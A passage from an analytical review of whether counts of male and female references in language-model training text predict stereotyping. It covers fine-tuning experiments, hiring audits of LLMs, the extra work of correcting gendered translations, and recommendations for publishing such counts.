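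They then fine-tuned three finished models, meaning they trained them a little further, on the rewritten text. They cite a 2022 study by Steed and colleagues, which found that biases in fine-tuning text influence a model's behavior more than biases in pretraining text do. That finding agrees with how quickly Derner and colleagues' models changed.

Bartl and Leavy used the original CrowS-Pairs and two other tests. HONEST measures how often a model completes a sentence about a man or a woman with a hurtful word. RedditBias compares how readily a model predicts stereotypical and altered versions of sentences from Reddit, and a negative score means that it favors the stereotype. The ranges below cover both versions of the text and two lengths of training:

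| Model | CrowS-Pairs (50% is best) | HONEST (0% is best) | RedditBias (negative is biased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before | 56.9% | 14.0% | −1.28 |
| GPT-2, after | 54.2% to 55.0% | 10.1% to 12.4% | −2.01 to −0.77 |
| Phi-1.5, before | 55.7% | 7.9% | −1.83 |
| Phi-1.5, after | 50.8% to 51.9% | 8.4% to 12.3% | −2.72 to −2.06 |
| RoBERTa, before | 60.2% | 3.5% | −0.50 |
| RoBERTa, after | 49.0% to 56.3% | 1.2% to 4.4% | −2.62 to 0.22 |

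All three models improved on CrowS-Pairs, but Phi-1.5 got worse on both other tests in every version. Someone who used only one of the tests could have concluded that the rewriting reduced bias or that it increased it. The improvements on CrowS-Pairs also involve a small number of sentences. The test has 262 pairs about gender, so the best result for GPT-2 came from a change in which sentence the model rated as more likely in about seven pairs.

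A more serious problem is that Bartl and Leavy didn't fine-tune any model on the original text, before the rewriting. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens of news and encyclopedia articles might change these scores whatever pronouns the articles contain, so the comparison can't separate the effect of neutral words from the effect of additional training.

In another experiment in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy trained word embeddings from scratch on about 250 million tokens, once with the original text as a control and once with a neutral version. The neutral version replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones. The association between gendered words and stereotypical professions fell from 0.97 to 0.76, and the association of male and female names with career and family fell from 1.28 to 1.06. The association between gender and science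 or the arts barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.19.

These reductions are modest, and they mostly disappear on a standardized scale that accounts for how much individual words vary. On that scale, the figure for professions fell from 1.49 to 1.48, and the one for science and the arts rose from 0.86 to 1.04. Only the link with computer science and childcare fell substantially, from 1.87 to 1.18.

Bartl and Leavy also took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly toward one gender in the original embeddings and had a program sort them into male and female. It was right 98% of the time with the original embeddings and 96% with the neutral ones. Removing "he" and "she" therefore left almost all of the information about gender in place, presumably because names and words such as "brother" still carried it. Someone counting only pronouns would have found no gendered words in the rewritten text and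 could not have calculated a ratio.

### Which changes affected stereotyping

Side by side, the experiments differ enormously in how much text they changed and in what they measured afterward:

| Experiment | Change to the text | Amount | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derner and colleagues | Added stories about men, women or both | 5,000 sentences | Gendered words in short stories | Ratio moved toward that of the added text |
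| Biderman and colleagues | Masculine pronouns made feminine | Last 7% or 21% of pretraining | Choice of pronoun; stereotypical sentences | Less stereotyping, reversed in the largest model |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | Pronouns reversed near certain jobs | 0.4% to 0.7% of tokens in a batch | Choice of profession | Smaller gap in accuracy for both edits |
| Hossain and colleagues | Genders balanced by swapping | A specially made training set | Probability of male and female words near jobs | Large fall in the bias score |
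| Bartl and Leavy, language models | Neutral nouns and pronouns | 514,000 tokens | Three bias tests | Tests disagreed |
| Bartl and Leavy, embeddings | Neutral nouns and pronouns | About 250 million tokens | Links between words | Small or no reduction |

Only Derner and colleagues measured how often models wrote about men and women when they could write about either, and they didn't measure stereotyping. The others measured stereotyping or related biases, mostly in sentences the models hadn't written. Changing how many men and women a text mentions can change how many a model mentions, at least when the text comes last in training and is very lopsided. Separately, changing which pronouns appear near which jobs can make a model less likely to match jobs with genders. None of these experiments showed that correcting the overall ratio alone reduces stereotyping, and the second inclusive-language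 experiment suggests that stereotypes can remain even after every "he" and "she" is removed.

A direct test would use two of the edits to the invented corpus. Researchers would train one model on text with extra sentences about women that mention no job, and another on text in which some of the engineers' and nurses' pronouns were swapped, leaving the totals unchanged. They would then have both models write stories, count the men and women, and check the gender of the engineers. If the first model wrote about more women but still made its engineers men, the overall ratio would be a poor guide to stereotyping, even where it affects output.

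## Evidence on effects on people

Most research on whether biased language models harm people concerns hiring, where a biased decision could keep somebody from getting a job. The method comes from correspondence experiments on human employers, in which researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare how many replies each name gets. To audit a language model, researchers give it the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the answers. No real applicant is involved, so an audit shows what a model would decide but not whether its decisions have affected anyone.

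### Résumés under men's and women's names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how closely their embeddings match that of a job description. They put names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the top 10% for each job. They ran 27 tests, one for each model in each of nine occupations. Résumés with men's names were selected significantly more often in 14 tests and those with women's names in 3, while 10 showed no clear difference.

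Among White names, women were ahead in seven tests and men in five; among Black names, women were ahead in 18 and men in four. It is hard to see how women could do better within each race but worse when the researchers pooled the same names. The cutoff for the top 10% falls in a different place in each comparison, which might partly explain the discrepancy. Wilson and Caliskan take the figures as evidence that race and gender interact, but they don't explain the pooled result.

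Most other audits found that models preferred women. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) reported that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined the scores that models give to job applicants. A later summary by the same researchers, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), covers five models and about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills. All five models scored women higher than men. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was 0.68 points out of 100 among Black candidates and 0.22 among White candidates. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, a White woman would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to advance than an equally qualified White man.

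*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. It then repeated the question with the names swapped, so that a stronger résumé couldn't favor either gender. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated résumés one at a time, the gender difference was negligible. The order of the résumés mattered more than gender, since the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

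In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they gave models simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. When they added details from a real company's careers page, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of women over men and Black candidates over White ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones, and the models' written explanations never mentioned either.

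In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview, using 48,048 pairs of candidates and about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 newer models favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

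Models' gender bias in pay often differed from their bias in hiring. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven older models and found that they were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. Across all industries, the gap was less than three cents per dollar.

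Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in more than the name. For example, one résumé described a woman as "understanding" and a man as "technical". In a follow-up with four models and 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in four of eight combinations. Stereotypically male descriptions raised it in all eight, whatever the name.

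| Audit | What the models decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Which résumés best match a job | Men ahead in 14 of 27 tests, women in 3 |
| VoxDev | A score from 0 to 100 | Women higher in all five models |
| Rozado | The better of two candidates | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Karvonen and Marks | Whether to interview | Women ahead when the prompt was realistic |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to offer a phone interview | One model favored men, ten favored women, two neither |
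| Gerszberg and colleagues | Whether to hire, and for how much | Women hired more often but usually offered less |
| Keita and colleagues | Expected salary | Men higher in all ten combinations |

Whether these gaps affect real applicants depends on how employers use the answers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that preferred certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, so a person who makes the final decision may not correct a biased model. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The ruling doesn't settle whether the tools discriminated.

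### Why a male-heavy corpus doesn't predict who gets hired

None of these audits measured the male-to-female ratio of a training corpus. Even if they had, the ratio wouldn't have shown whether a model's decisions would favor men or women, because it compares how often each appears in the text. A model's hiring decisions depend on what it has learned to associate with male and female applicants.

Suppose a corpus contains 400 stories about male applicants, 280 of whom get the job, and 100 about female applicants, 80 of whom get it. The male-to-female ratio is 4:1. A model that followed these stories exactly would hire a candidate of a given gender with the probability

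applicants of that gender who get the job ÷ all applicants of that gender,

which is 70% for men and 80% for women. Adding 3,600 more stories about men, with the same success rate, would raise the ratio to 40:1 without changing either probability.

The links between genders and particular jobs are more relevant. In Rozado's experiment, the models were more likely to choose women for professions in which more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. But they chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Associations with jobs may therefore explain why the preference for women was stronger in some professions than in others, but not why the models preferred women overall. The stories written by post-trained OLMo models showed a similar pattern, with more women overall but nearly the same ranking of jobs.

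Post-training is one plausible cause of the overall advantage. An and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias, and Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training explain the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and newer models. Their evidence is indirect, because they had only one model from 2023 and it was already post-trained. Rozado leaves open whether the cause is pretraining, post-training or something else.

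The same model can also favor different genders in different experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' experiment but invited men to interviews more often in Gao and colleagues'. OpenAI released several versions of this model, so the two experiments may have used different ones. But Karvonen and Marks saw gaps appear when they changed only the prompt. They also shrank the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points by adjusting the numbers inside open models while the models ran, without changing the training text.

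The job advertisement matters too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi used 40 invented advertisements to ask six small models how strongly they would recommend jobs to candidates. Female candidates got lower scores when an advertisement used words about dominance and achievement, such as "competitive", and words about cooperation partly reversed this. The job titles changed with the wording, for example from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the main comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in a Japanese context, likewise suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions.

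Some evidence suggests that word frequencies can affect a hiring decision, but it concerns names. Wilson and Caliskan checked how often first names appear in Dolma, the corpus behind the older OLMo models, because the training text for the models they tested was private. In their main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names, in proportion to the American population, and White names were preferred in 85% of tests. When they used White names that were about as common as the Black names, Black names were preferred in 52% of tests and White names in 22%.

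The two sets of White names may also differ in other ways, such as the age they suggest. Wilson and Caliskan report this reversal only for race. A name's frequency is also weak evidence of the male-to-female ratio. In Dolma, "Sarah" is about three times as common as "Brent", even though most occupations in the corpus lean male.

### The cost of correcting a translation

Unequal service is easier to measure, because researchers can time people as they deal with a system's mistakes. A woman who uses a program to translate her biography from English into Italian may find that it has described her with masculine forms, which she then has to correct. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured the work this takes. They gave translations from Google Translate to 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students. For each translated sentence, one person made sure it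 referred to a woman and another made sure it referred to a man. Each row of the table covers 250 sentences, with times in hours and minutes:

| Translation | Time for feminine | Time for masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, first person | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
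| Italian, gender unclear | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender unclear | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, gender unclear | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender unclear, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

The feminine versions took longer to edit in every row of the results, and about twice as long on average. Savoldi and colleagues say the feminine versions also needed four times as much editing, though the averages in their results give about 3.2 times. The gap in time was smallest when the English sentence contained a clue such as "she", so part of the problem is that the program has to pick a gender when there is no clue.

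They also estimated what this would cost. Some translators charge more when a text needs heavier editing. Under one such price list, correcting the three sets of Italian sentences that professionals edited would cost €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones, so the feminine versions would cost 14% more. The difference depends on a threshold in the price list, which the feminine versions only just crossed. If the translator charges by the word instead, both versions cost the customer €177.30, and the translator is not paid for the extra work.

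All the sentences required a choice of gender, so the difference would be smaller in most ordinary documents. The participants also weren't correcting texts about themselves. Still, this is the most direct evidence of a burden on people in any of these studies, because the participants actually spent the extra time.

Savoldi and colleagues then checked whether a standard bias score could have predicted the extra work. The score compares each translation with a correct feminine version and a correct masculine version, and measures how much closer it is to one than to the other. Across sentences, the score's correlation was −0.19 with the gap in editing and −0.18 with the gap in time. The negative sign is expected, because a better match should mean less work, but correlations this small account for only about 4% of the variation between sentences.

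The score might do better at ranking whole translation systems, since differences between individual sentences could average out, but Savoldi and colleagues had only one system and couldn't test this. The score uses the translation that people had to correct, while a male-to-female ratio describes the text that came before it. If the score predicts the correction work this poorly for individual sentences, we shouldn't assume that the ratio predicts it well.

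Savoldi and colleagues didn't measure a corpus ratio either, but a male-heavy corpus is a more plausible explanation here than in hiring. When an English sentence doesn't reveal a person's gender, a program that favors the more common form will usually use the masculine. The speech translation programs that Conti and colleagues tested favored masculine forms when they had no audio of the speaker. The relevant count is how often each form of a particular word, such as "diventato" or "diventata", appears, not the ratio for the whole corpus.

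### What readers and viewers come to believe

Representational harm is harder to measure than lost time or money, but researchers can show people different texts or images and compare their beliefs afterward. In 2011, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay wrote some job advertisements with more stereotypically masculine words, such as "competitive" and "dominant", and others with more feminine ones, such as "support" and "understand". Readers of the masculine versions thought that more men worked in those jobs, and women found the jobs less appealing. The women's expectation that they wouldn't belong explained the lower appeal better than doubts about their skills did.

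This is good evidence that wording can affect what people want to do, but none of those words marks anyone as male or female. A job advertisement that addresses the reader as "you" may contain no male or female references, so it would have no male-to-female ratio. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also had language models play job seekers, but the models' reactions can't show how human readers respond.

Experiments with images come closer to testing the effect of frequency. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) found that changing the proportions of men and women in image search results for a job shifted people's estimates of how many men and women do it. In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) varied the shares of women and people of color in such results. These shares affected people's impressions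 of a job and whether they felt they would belong in it, and the effects depended on the viewer's gender and race.

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared more than a million images with billions of words of text for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker". Gender associations were stronger in the images, and women were more underrepresented in them than in the text. In an experiment, people who searched Google for images of occupations ended up with more gendered beliefs about those occupations than people who searched for written descriptions. The experiment varied whether people saw images or text, so it can't show what would happen if the same kind of text mentioned more women.

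The 2025 study *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* found that online images and videos showed women as younger than men across occupations, and that nine language models had similar associations. A male-to-female ratio can't detect this pattern, which would remain even if men and women appeared in equal numbers. Searching for images of occupations strengthened this bias in people's beliefs and hiring preferences. ChatGPT also assumed that women were younger and less experienced when it wrote résumés, and it rated older men more highly when it evaluated résumés.

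These experiments, together with the evidence that readers often take generic masculines to mean men, show that what people read and see can change what they believe. The two experiments that varied the proportion of women did so within particular jobs, using images. None of the experiments changed only the overall ratio of a text. To do that, researchers could give two groups the same articles about doctors and engineers, and give one group extra articles about women with no stated job. If both groups then gave the same estimates of how many doctors and engineers are women, the overall ratio would have had no effect on those beliefs.

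### Whether being left out is itself a harm

Some researchers reject the assumption behind looking for these effects, which is that a lopsided text does harm only if something changes for somebody later. Derner and colleagues count underrepresentation itself as a representational harm, and Blodgett and colleagues hold that such harms matter even when nobody loses a job as a result. An analogy with voting supports their view. Officials who wrongly turn someone away from a polling station harm that person even if one more vote would not have changed the result.

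The analogy depends on the person's right to vote. It fits some omissions well. If the official history of a laboratory leaves out the woman who made its main discovery, the author has wronged her, even if no reader thinks less of women as a result. The analogy is weaker for a count of words in billions of web pages, where it is unclear who had a claim to be mentioned.

Critics could also object that this view makes the claim of harm impossible to test, since no finding about applicants, translators or readers could count against it. Its defenders can reply that whether an omission is unfair is a moral question that experiments can't settle. This reply is reasonable, but it means they have to argue why a particular omission is unfair, which they can't do just by citing a ratio of 4:1.

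If being left out is itself the harm, the male-to-female ratio doesn't need to predict further effects, but it is still a poor measure of who was left out. Translation alone can change the ratio without leaving anyone out, as in the paired English and Spanish sentences. Counting people by role and comparing the counts with a baseline would be a better measure.

Anyone who counts omission as a harm would also have to decide where it takes place. Hardly anyone reads a pretraining corpus, but many people read what models write. If the harm lies in the output, a ratio for the corpus can be misleading, because recent models often make most of their main characters women when asked for stories about workers. Men would then be the ones left out. Someone who considers this less serious than leaving out women needs a further reason, such as Corvi and colleagues' idea that representational harm entrenches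 an existing social hierarchy.

If being left out isn't a harm by itself, the ratio matters only as far as it predicts effects on people. Testing whether it does would require several models whose training text is available, so that researchers could count the male and female references in it. The models would evaluate the same résumés or translate the same biographies, and the researchers would check whether women fared worse with models trained on more male-heavy text. Most of the models in the hiring audits can't be used for this because their developers keep the training text private. Versions of the OLMo models that differed only in their training text would be a good place to start.

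## The argument for counting before testing model outputs

In an earlier version of their paper, which covered only Spanish, Derner and colleagues grant that treating an imbalance of gendered words as a measure of bias "can be viewed as simplifying the problem", but they still call it "an essential first step". The main text of the June 2025 version omits this passage. They argue that a developer should first measure the plainest kind of bias, text that ignores women, and then use the result to address subtler kinds in a model's output. They were part of a project to train language models from scratch in languages other than English, so they had a practical reason to ask what to do with a corpus before training.

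The claim that counting should come first is easier to defend than the claim that it is essential. The training text exists before the model does, so its male and female references can be counted before any outputs are tested. But researchers have found gender gaps in hiring decisions, stories and translations without counting anything in the training text. A count becomes necessary when somebody wants to edit that text or find out whether it caused a gap.

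### What the argument assumes

Derner and colleagues don't set out their argument in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A count is cheap.
2. A developer can make it before training, while the text is still easy to change.
3. The result doesn't depend on how anyone words a prompt.
4. The count shows which part of the corpus to change.

Counting with a word list is cheap, but counting with a language model is cheap only for samples. Derner and colleagues spent about $70 on eight samples of 1,000 Spanish sentences, or just under a cent per sentence. At that price, all 15.25 million Spanish sentences in CCAligned would cost about $133,000, and CCAligned is tiny compared with a corpus of several trillion tokens. A sample of about 3,500 sentences would cost about $30 and contain enough words to estimate the male share to within about three percentage points, if the words were independent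 of one another. Labeling sentences by hand to check the model's accuracy could easily cost more.

The Valencian text that Derner and colleagues counted, 1.3 billion tokens of official bulletins and parliamentary documents, was gathered to train a model called Aitana-6.3B. Counting could be more useful before training, when a developer can easily add or drop documents, than afterward, when the same change means training the model again. However, Derner and colleagues' own experiment weakens the case for catching the problem early, because further training on only 5,000 sentences, about women or about both genders, significantly reduced the surplus of male words in what the models wrote.

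Counting requires no prompt, which is an advantage because the choice of prompt can reverse the result. GPT-4o, for example, wrote mostly about women in one study and used mostly male words in another. The choice of word list can also reverse the result of a count, but the count is still repeatable, since anyone who uses the same list and text will get the same number.

Whether a count shows what to change depends on how finely the researcher divides the corpus. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias tests for language models, searched several common training datasets for documents containing "male" and "female":

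| Dataset | Documents with "male" | Documents with "female" | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News (a programmers' forum) | 1.05% | 0.94% | 1.12:1 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 2.24% | 2.69% | 0.83:1 |
| Common Crawl | 2.70% | 3.49% | 0.77:1 |
| English Wikipedia | 2.50% | 3.75% | 0.67:1 |

Hacker News stands out, with 3.8 documents containing "he" for each one containing "she". A developer might use less of it for that reason, but even dropping it would barely change the total, because the weighted average for all the datasets is almost the same as the figure for Common Crawl alone. A breakdown by source is useful for editing the data only if it also gives the size of each source.

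Even then, a developer can't tell from a count how to edit the text. Derner and colleagues suggest three remedies for a corpus full of "el doctor". A developer could rewrite the phrase as "el personal médico" (the medical staff), add sentences about "la doctora", or show the model masculine terms less often during training. All three lower the ratio, but rewriting the phrase doesn't add any references to women.

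### Which developers have published counts

Muller and colleagues recommend that researchers report a dataset's gender distribution along with a system's performance, so that people who adopt the system know about any imbalance. They also released their counting program. They name two developers' reports, Google's for PaLM 2 and Meta's for Llama 2, that discuss how often gendered terms appear in pretraining text.

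*Llama 2* (2023) reports 1.8 documents with "he" for each one with "she". Meta suggests the model may therefore learn less about contexts that mention "she" and write "he" more often. It adds that Google found a similar difference in the data for the first PaLM model in 2022. *ROBBIE* reports that 30% of the PaLM text samples had male pronouns and 14% had female ones, a ratio of about 2.1:1.

Documentation seems to have become thinner since then. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to learn how developers remove harmful text. They found that detailed self-assessments had given way to generic descriptions. The developers' reports for ten of the listed models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filtering strategy. The survey covers filters, not counts of men and women, and its newest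 models date from 2024. Gadhia and colleagues (2026), working outside the developer, made a more recent count of the text used in the first stage of OLMo 3's post-training. They could do so because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data.

Most developers don't publish their training text, so outside researchers can test a closed model's output but can't count the references in its corpus. This is a serious practical objection to making counts the first step for everyone. *Llama 2* partly answers it by reporting a count, but Meta didn't publish the text. Readers have to trust the company's number, and they can't repeat the count with a different word list or look up which jobs the women in the text had.

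A published count is also of little use if readers can't tell what it counts. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how models handle pronouns, gives these figures for three public corpora:

| Corpus | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 1.6:1 |
| OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 2.9:1 |
| The Pile | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 2.4:1 |

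The paper's text describes the numbers as counts of single words, but the caption describes them as counts of documents. OpenWebText has only about eight million documents, so the 15.8 million given for that dataset, at least, must be a count of words. Someone who trusted the caption and compared these ratios with Llama 2's would be comparing words with documents.

### Whether changes to the text survive later training

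People read a model's output, not its training text, so testing the output gets closer to any harm. Defenders of counting can reply that an output test reveals a problem without revealing its source. That reply works only if the source is in the word frequencies, and *ROBBIE* found no strong evidence that the biases of the models it tested directly reflect how often terms appear in training text. That finding is weak evidence about the number of women in a model's stories, though, because *ROBBIE* mostly measured how often models wrote something toxic or disparaging about a group.

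Post-training can also reverse the skew, as it did in the OLMo models. One answer is to count the post-training text too. Gadhia and colleagues did this and found that the surplus of female words was probably too small to explain the model's shift toward women. The count helped diagnose the shift, but only the outputs could have revealed it.

Corrections may disappear when someone fine-tunes a model for a particular task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa. In one of their two tasks, the model learned to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they calculated

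share of "she" biographies identified correctly ÷ share of "he" biographies identified correctly.

The model correctly identified surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography had used "he". Steed and colleagues then weakened the links between gender and occupation inside the model before fine-tuning it, but the gap for surgeons stayed about the same. They also fine-tuned a version with no pretraining, and its gaps across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. This version can't have learned a bias from pretraining text, so the biographies must have been enough to produce most of this pattern.

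Counting the fine-tuning text instead seems useful for predicting the bias but much less so for correcting it. Women's share of the biographies in an occupation predicted the gap well, and a 10% increase in that share went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio above. But when Steed and colleagues dropped biographies to even out "he" and "she" within each occupation, the pretrained model's gaps hardly changed. They point out that dropping biographies changes the totals but not the sentences in which the remaining words appear.

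Steed and colleagues changed the numbers inside a finished model, not the text used for pretraining, and they tested RoBERTa on sorting texts, not writing them. So their result doesn't rule out that an edited corpus would produce a fairer chatbot. They also cite a more hopeful earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), in which researchers trained a model to be less biased and then fine-tuned it without further correction. According to Steed and colleagues, the study showed that the first step can reduce bias in later tasks. But that step used a special training objective, not a corpus with equal numbers of men and women.

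Many people adapt a model only by writing a prompt, without changing its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave four models sentences from WinoBias, first as plain text to continue and then as a question with instructions. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The scores with and without instructions correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. For Mistral and Falcon, the scores of the base model and the version trained on instructions correlated above 0.98.

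A correlation this high means the occupations kept nearly the same order and relative spacing, but the size of the bias can still change. For the largest Llama 3 model tested, instructions alone reduced the average gap from 22 percentage points to 10. Similarly, post-training the OLMo models raised the number of women but left the ranking of jobs almost unchanged. If this pattern is general, the links between genders and jobs change less in later training than the overall totals do. A developer with time for only one count would then do better to count men and women by job than to count them overall.

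### Counting before and after a filter

Counting a text both before and after filtering can be more informative than counting it once. Developers filter web text to remove pornography, hate speech and low-quality pages, and a filter might also remove mentions of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They used software to find people's names, then looked the names up in Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender and origin. The average sample contained 100,548 mentions of men and 27,477 of women.

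Stranisci and Hardmeier report the losses separately for Western people and for "post-colonial" people, a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. Combining the two groups gives these results (the published percentages are rounded, so the last digit of the ratios after filtering is approximate):

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Ratio afterward |
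|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.66:1 |
| List of obscene words, used for C4 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 3.73:1 |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 3.66:1 |
| Toxicity classifier, Perspective | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.66:1 |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.68:1 |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Pile | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.68:1 |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 3.53:1 |
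| Quality: similar to OpenWebText | 44.3% | 33.2% | 3.05:1 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women rarer. All five filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, but even the obscene-word list, which had the largest effect, raised the overall ratio of men to women by less than 2%. That list also removed a smaller share of the mentions of post-colonial men (1.6%) than of Western men (2.3%), so the filters didn't make every vulnerable group rarer relative to the rest.

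A breakdown by occupation shows more than the totals. Among Western women, the filters for harmful text most often removed text about pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the five most common before filtering. The men in the removed text had much the same occupations as the men in the original text. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing pornographic material isn't necessarily bad. But a developer who saw only the ratio move from 3.66:1 to 3.73:1 couldn't tell whether the filter had removed pornography or articles about actresses.

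Choosing a filter by its ratio can even mean choosing one that makes harmful sentences more common. Selecting pages similar to OpenWebText brought the sample closest to parity, at 3.05:1. But this filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so these sentences became about a quarter more common. The study also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it can't show how filters affect mentions of little-known people, such as most nurses or mothers.

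### False comfort from a balanced total

A developer can reach a ratio of 1:1 without writing anything new. Suppose a corpus has 800 mentions of men and 200 of women, in separate passages. Of the men, 160 are engineers and 80 appear as somebody's husband or father. Of the women, 10 are engineers and 120 appear as somebody's wife or mother. The developer copies the passages about women until each appears four times:

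| | Original | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Male-to-female ratio | 4:1 | 1:1 |
| Women who are engineers | 10 | 40 |
| Women who appear as wives or mothers | 120 | 480 |
| Share of women who appear as wives or mothers | 60% | 60% |
| Women's share of engineers | 6% | 20% |
| Women's share of all spouses and parents | 60% | 86% |

The corpus now has four times as many stereotyped passages about women as before. It is better in one way, because the training text has "she" near "engineer" more often, but it also assigns family roles almost entirely to women. Training a model on only a quarter of the passages about men, which is close to one of Derner and colleagues' remedies, would produce exactly the same percentages.

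Defenders of counting can fairly reply that the repair is at fault, not the count. The total correctly showed that women were rare. The danger comes from using that total as the target, and counting the roles again after the repair would expose the problem with little extra work.

### A count worth publishing

A developer or researcher who wants others to be able to use a count could proceed like this:

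1. Choose a baseline and give the reason for it before seeing the result.
2. Publish the whole word list, or the prompt and the exact version of the model that did the counting. Add the result from at least one other list.
3. State whether the numbers refer to words, documents or people.
4. Give an interval, calculated by resampling whole documents where possible.
5. Label a sample by hand and report the errors for each gender separately.
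6. Give a ratio for each source, along with the source's share of the corpus.
7. Count how often men and women appear in particular jobs and family roles.
8. Test what the model writes.

Counts need checking for errors in each language, because short words often have a second meaning. Belem and colleagues warn that the Pile contains some Spanish, in which "he" means "I have", so a search for the English pronoun may overcount references to men. In Vietnamese, "ba" means both "father" and "three". Muller and colleagues' program mistook "three" for "father" in a news sentence about the sale of a pharmacy chain three years earlier.

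Separate ratios matter because sources can lean in opposite directions. Muller and colleagues found that Lithuanian news leaned toward masculine nouns and Lithuanian web pages toward feminine ones. Source sizes also matter, because researchers often take equal samples from unequal sources. Derner and colleagues drew 2,000 sentences from each of three groups of Valencian documents. One group, the official journals of the regional government, supplies 87% of the tokens, but a plain average of the three ratios would give it a third of the weight.

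The output test should measure whatever the count led the researchers to expect. Meta's count suggested that Llama 2 might write "he" more often than "she". The BOLD test in the same report measures how positive the model is when it writes about different groups, which doesn't check that prediction. To check it, Meta could have asked the model for stories about people of unstated gender and counted the men and women in them, before and after post-training.
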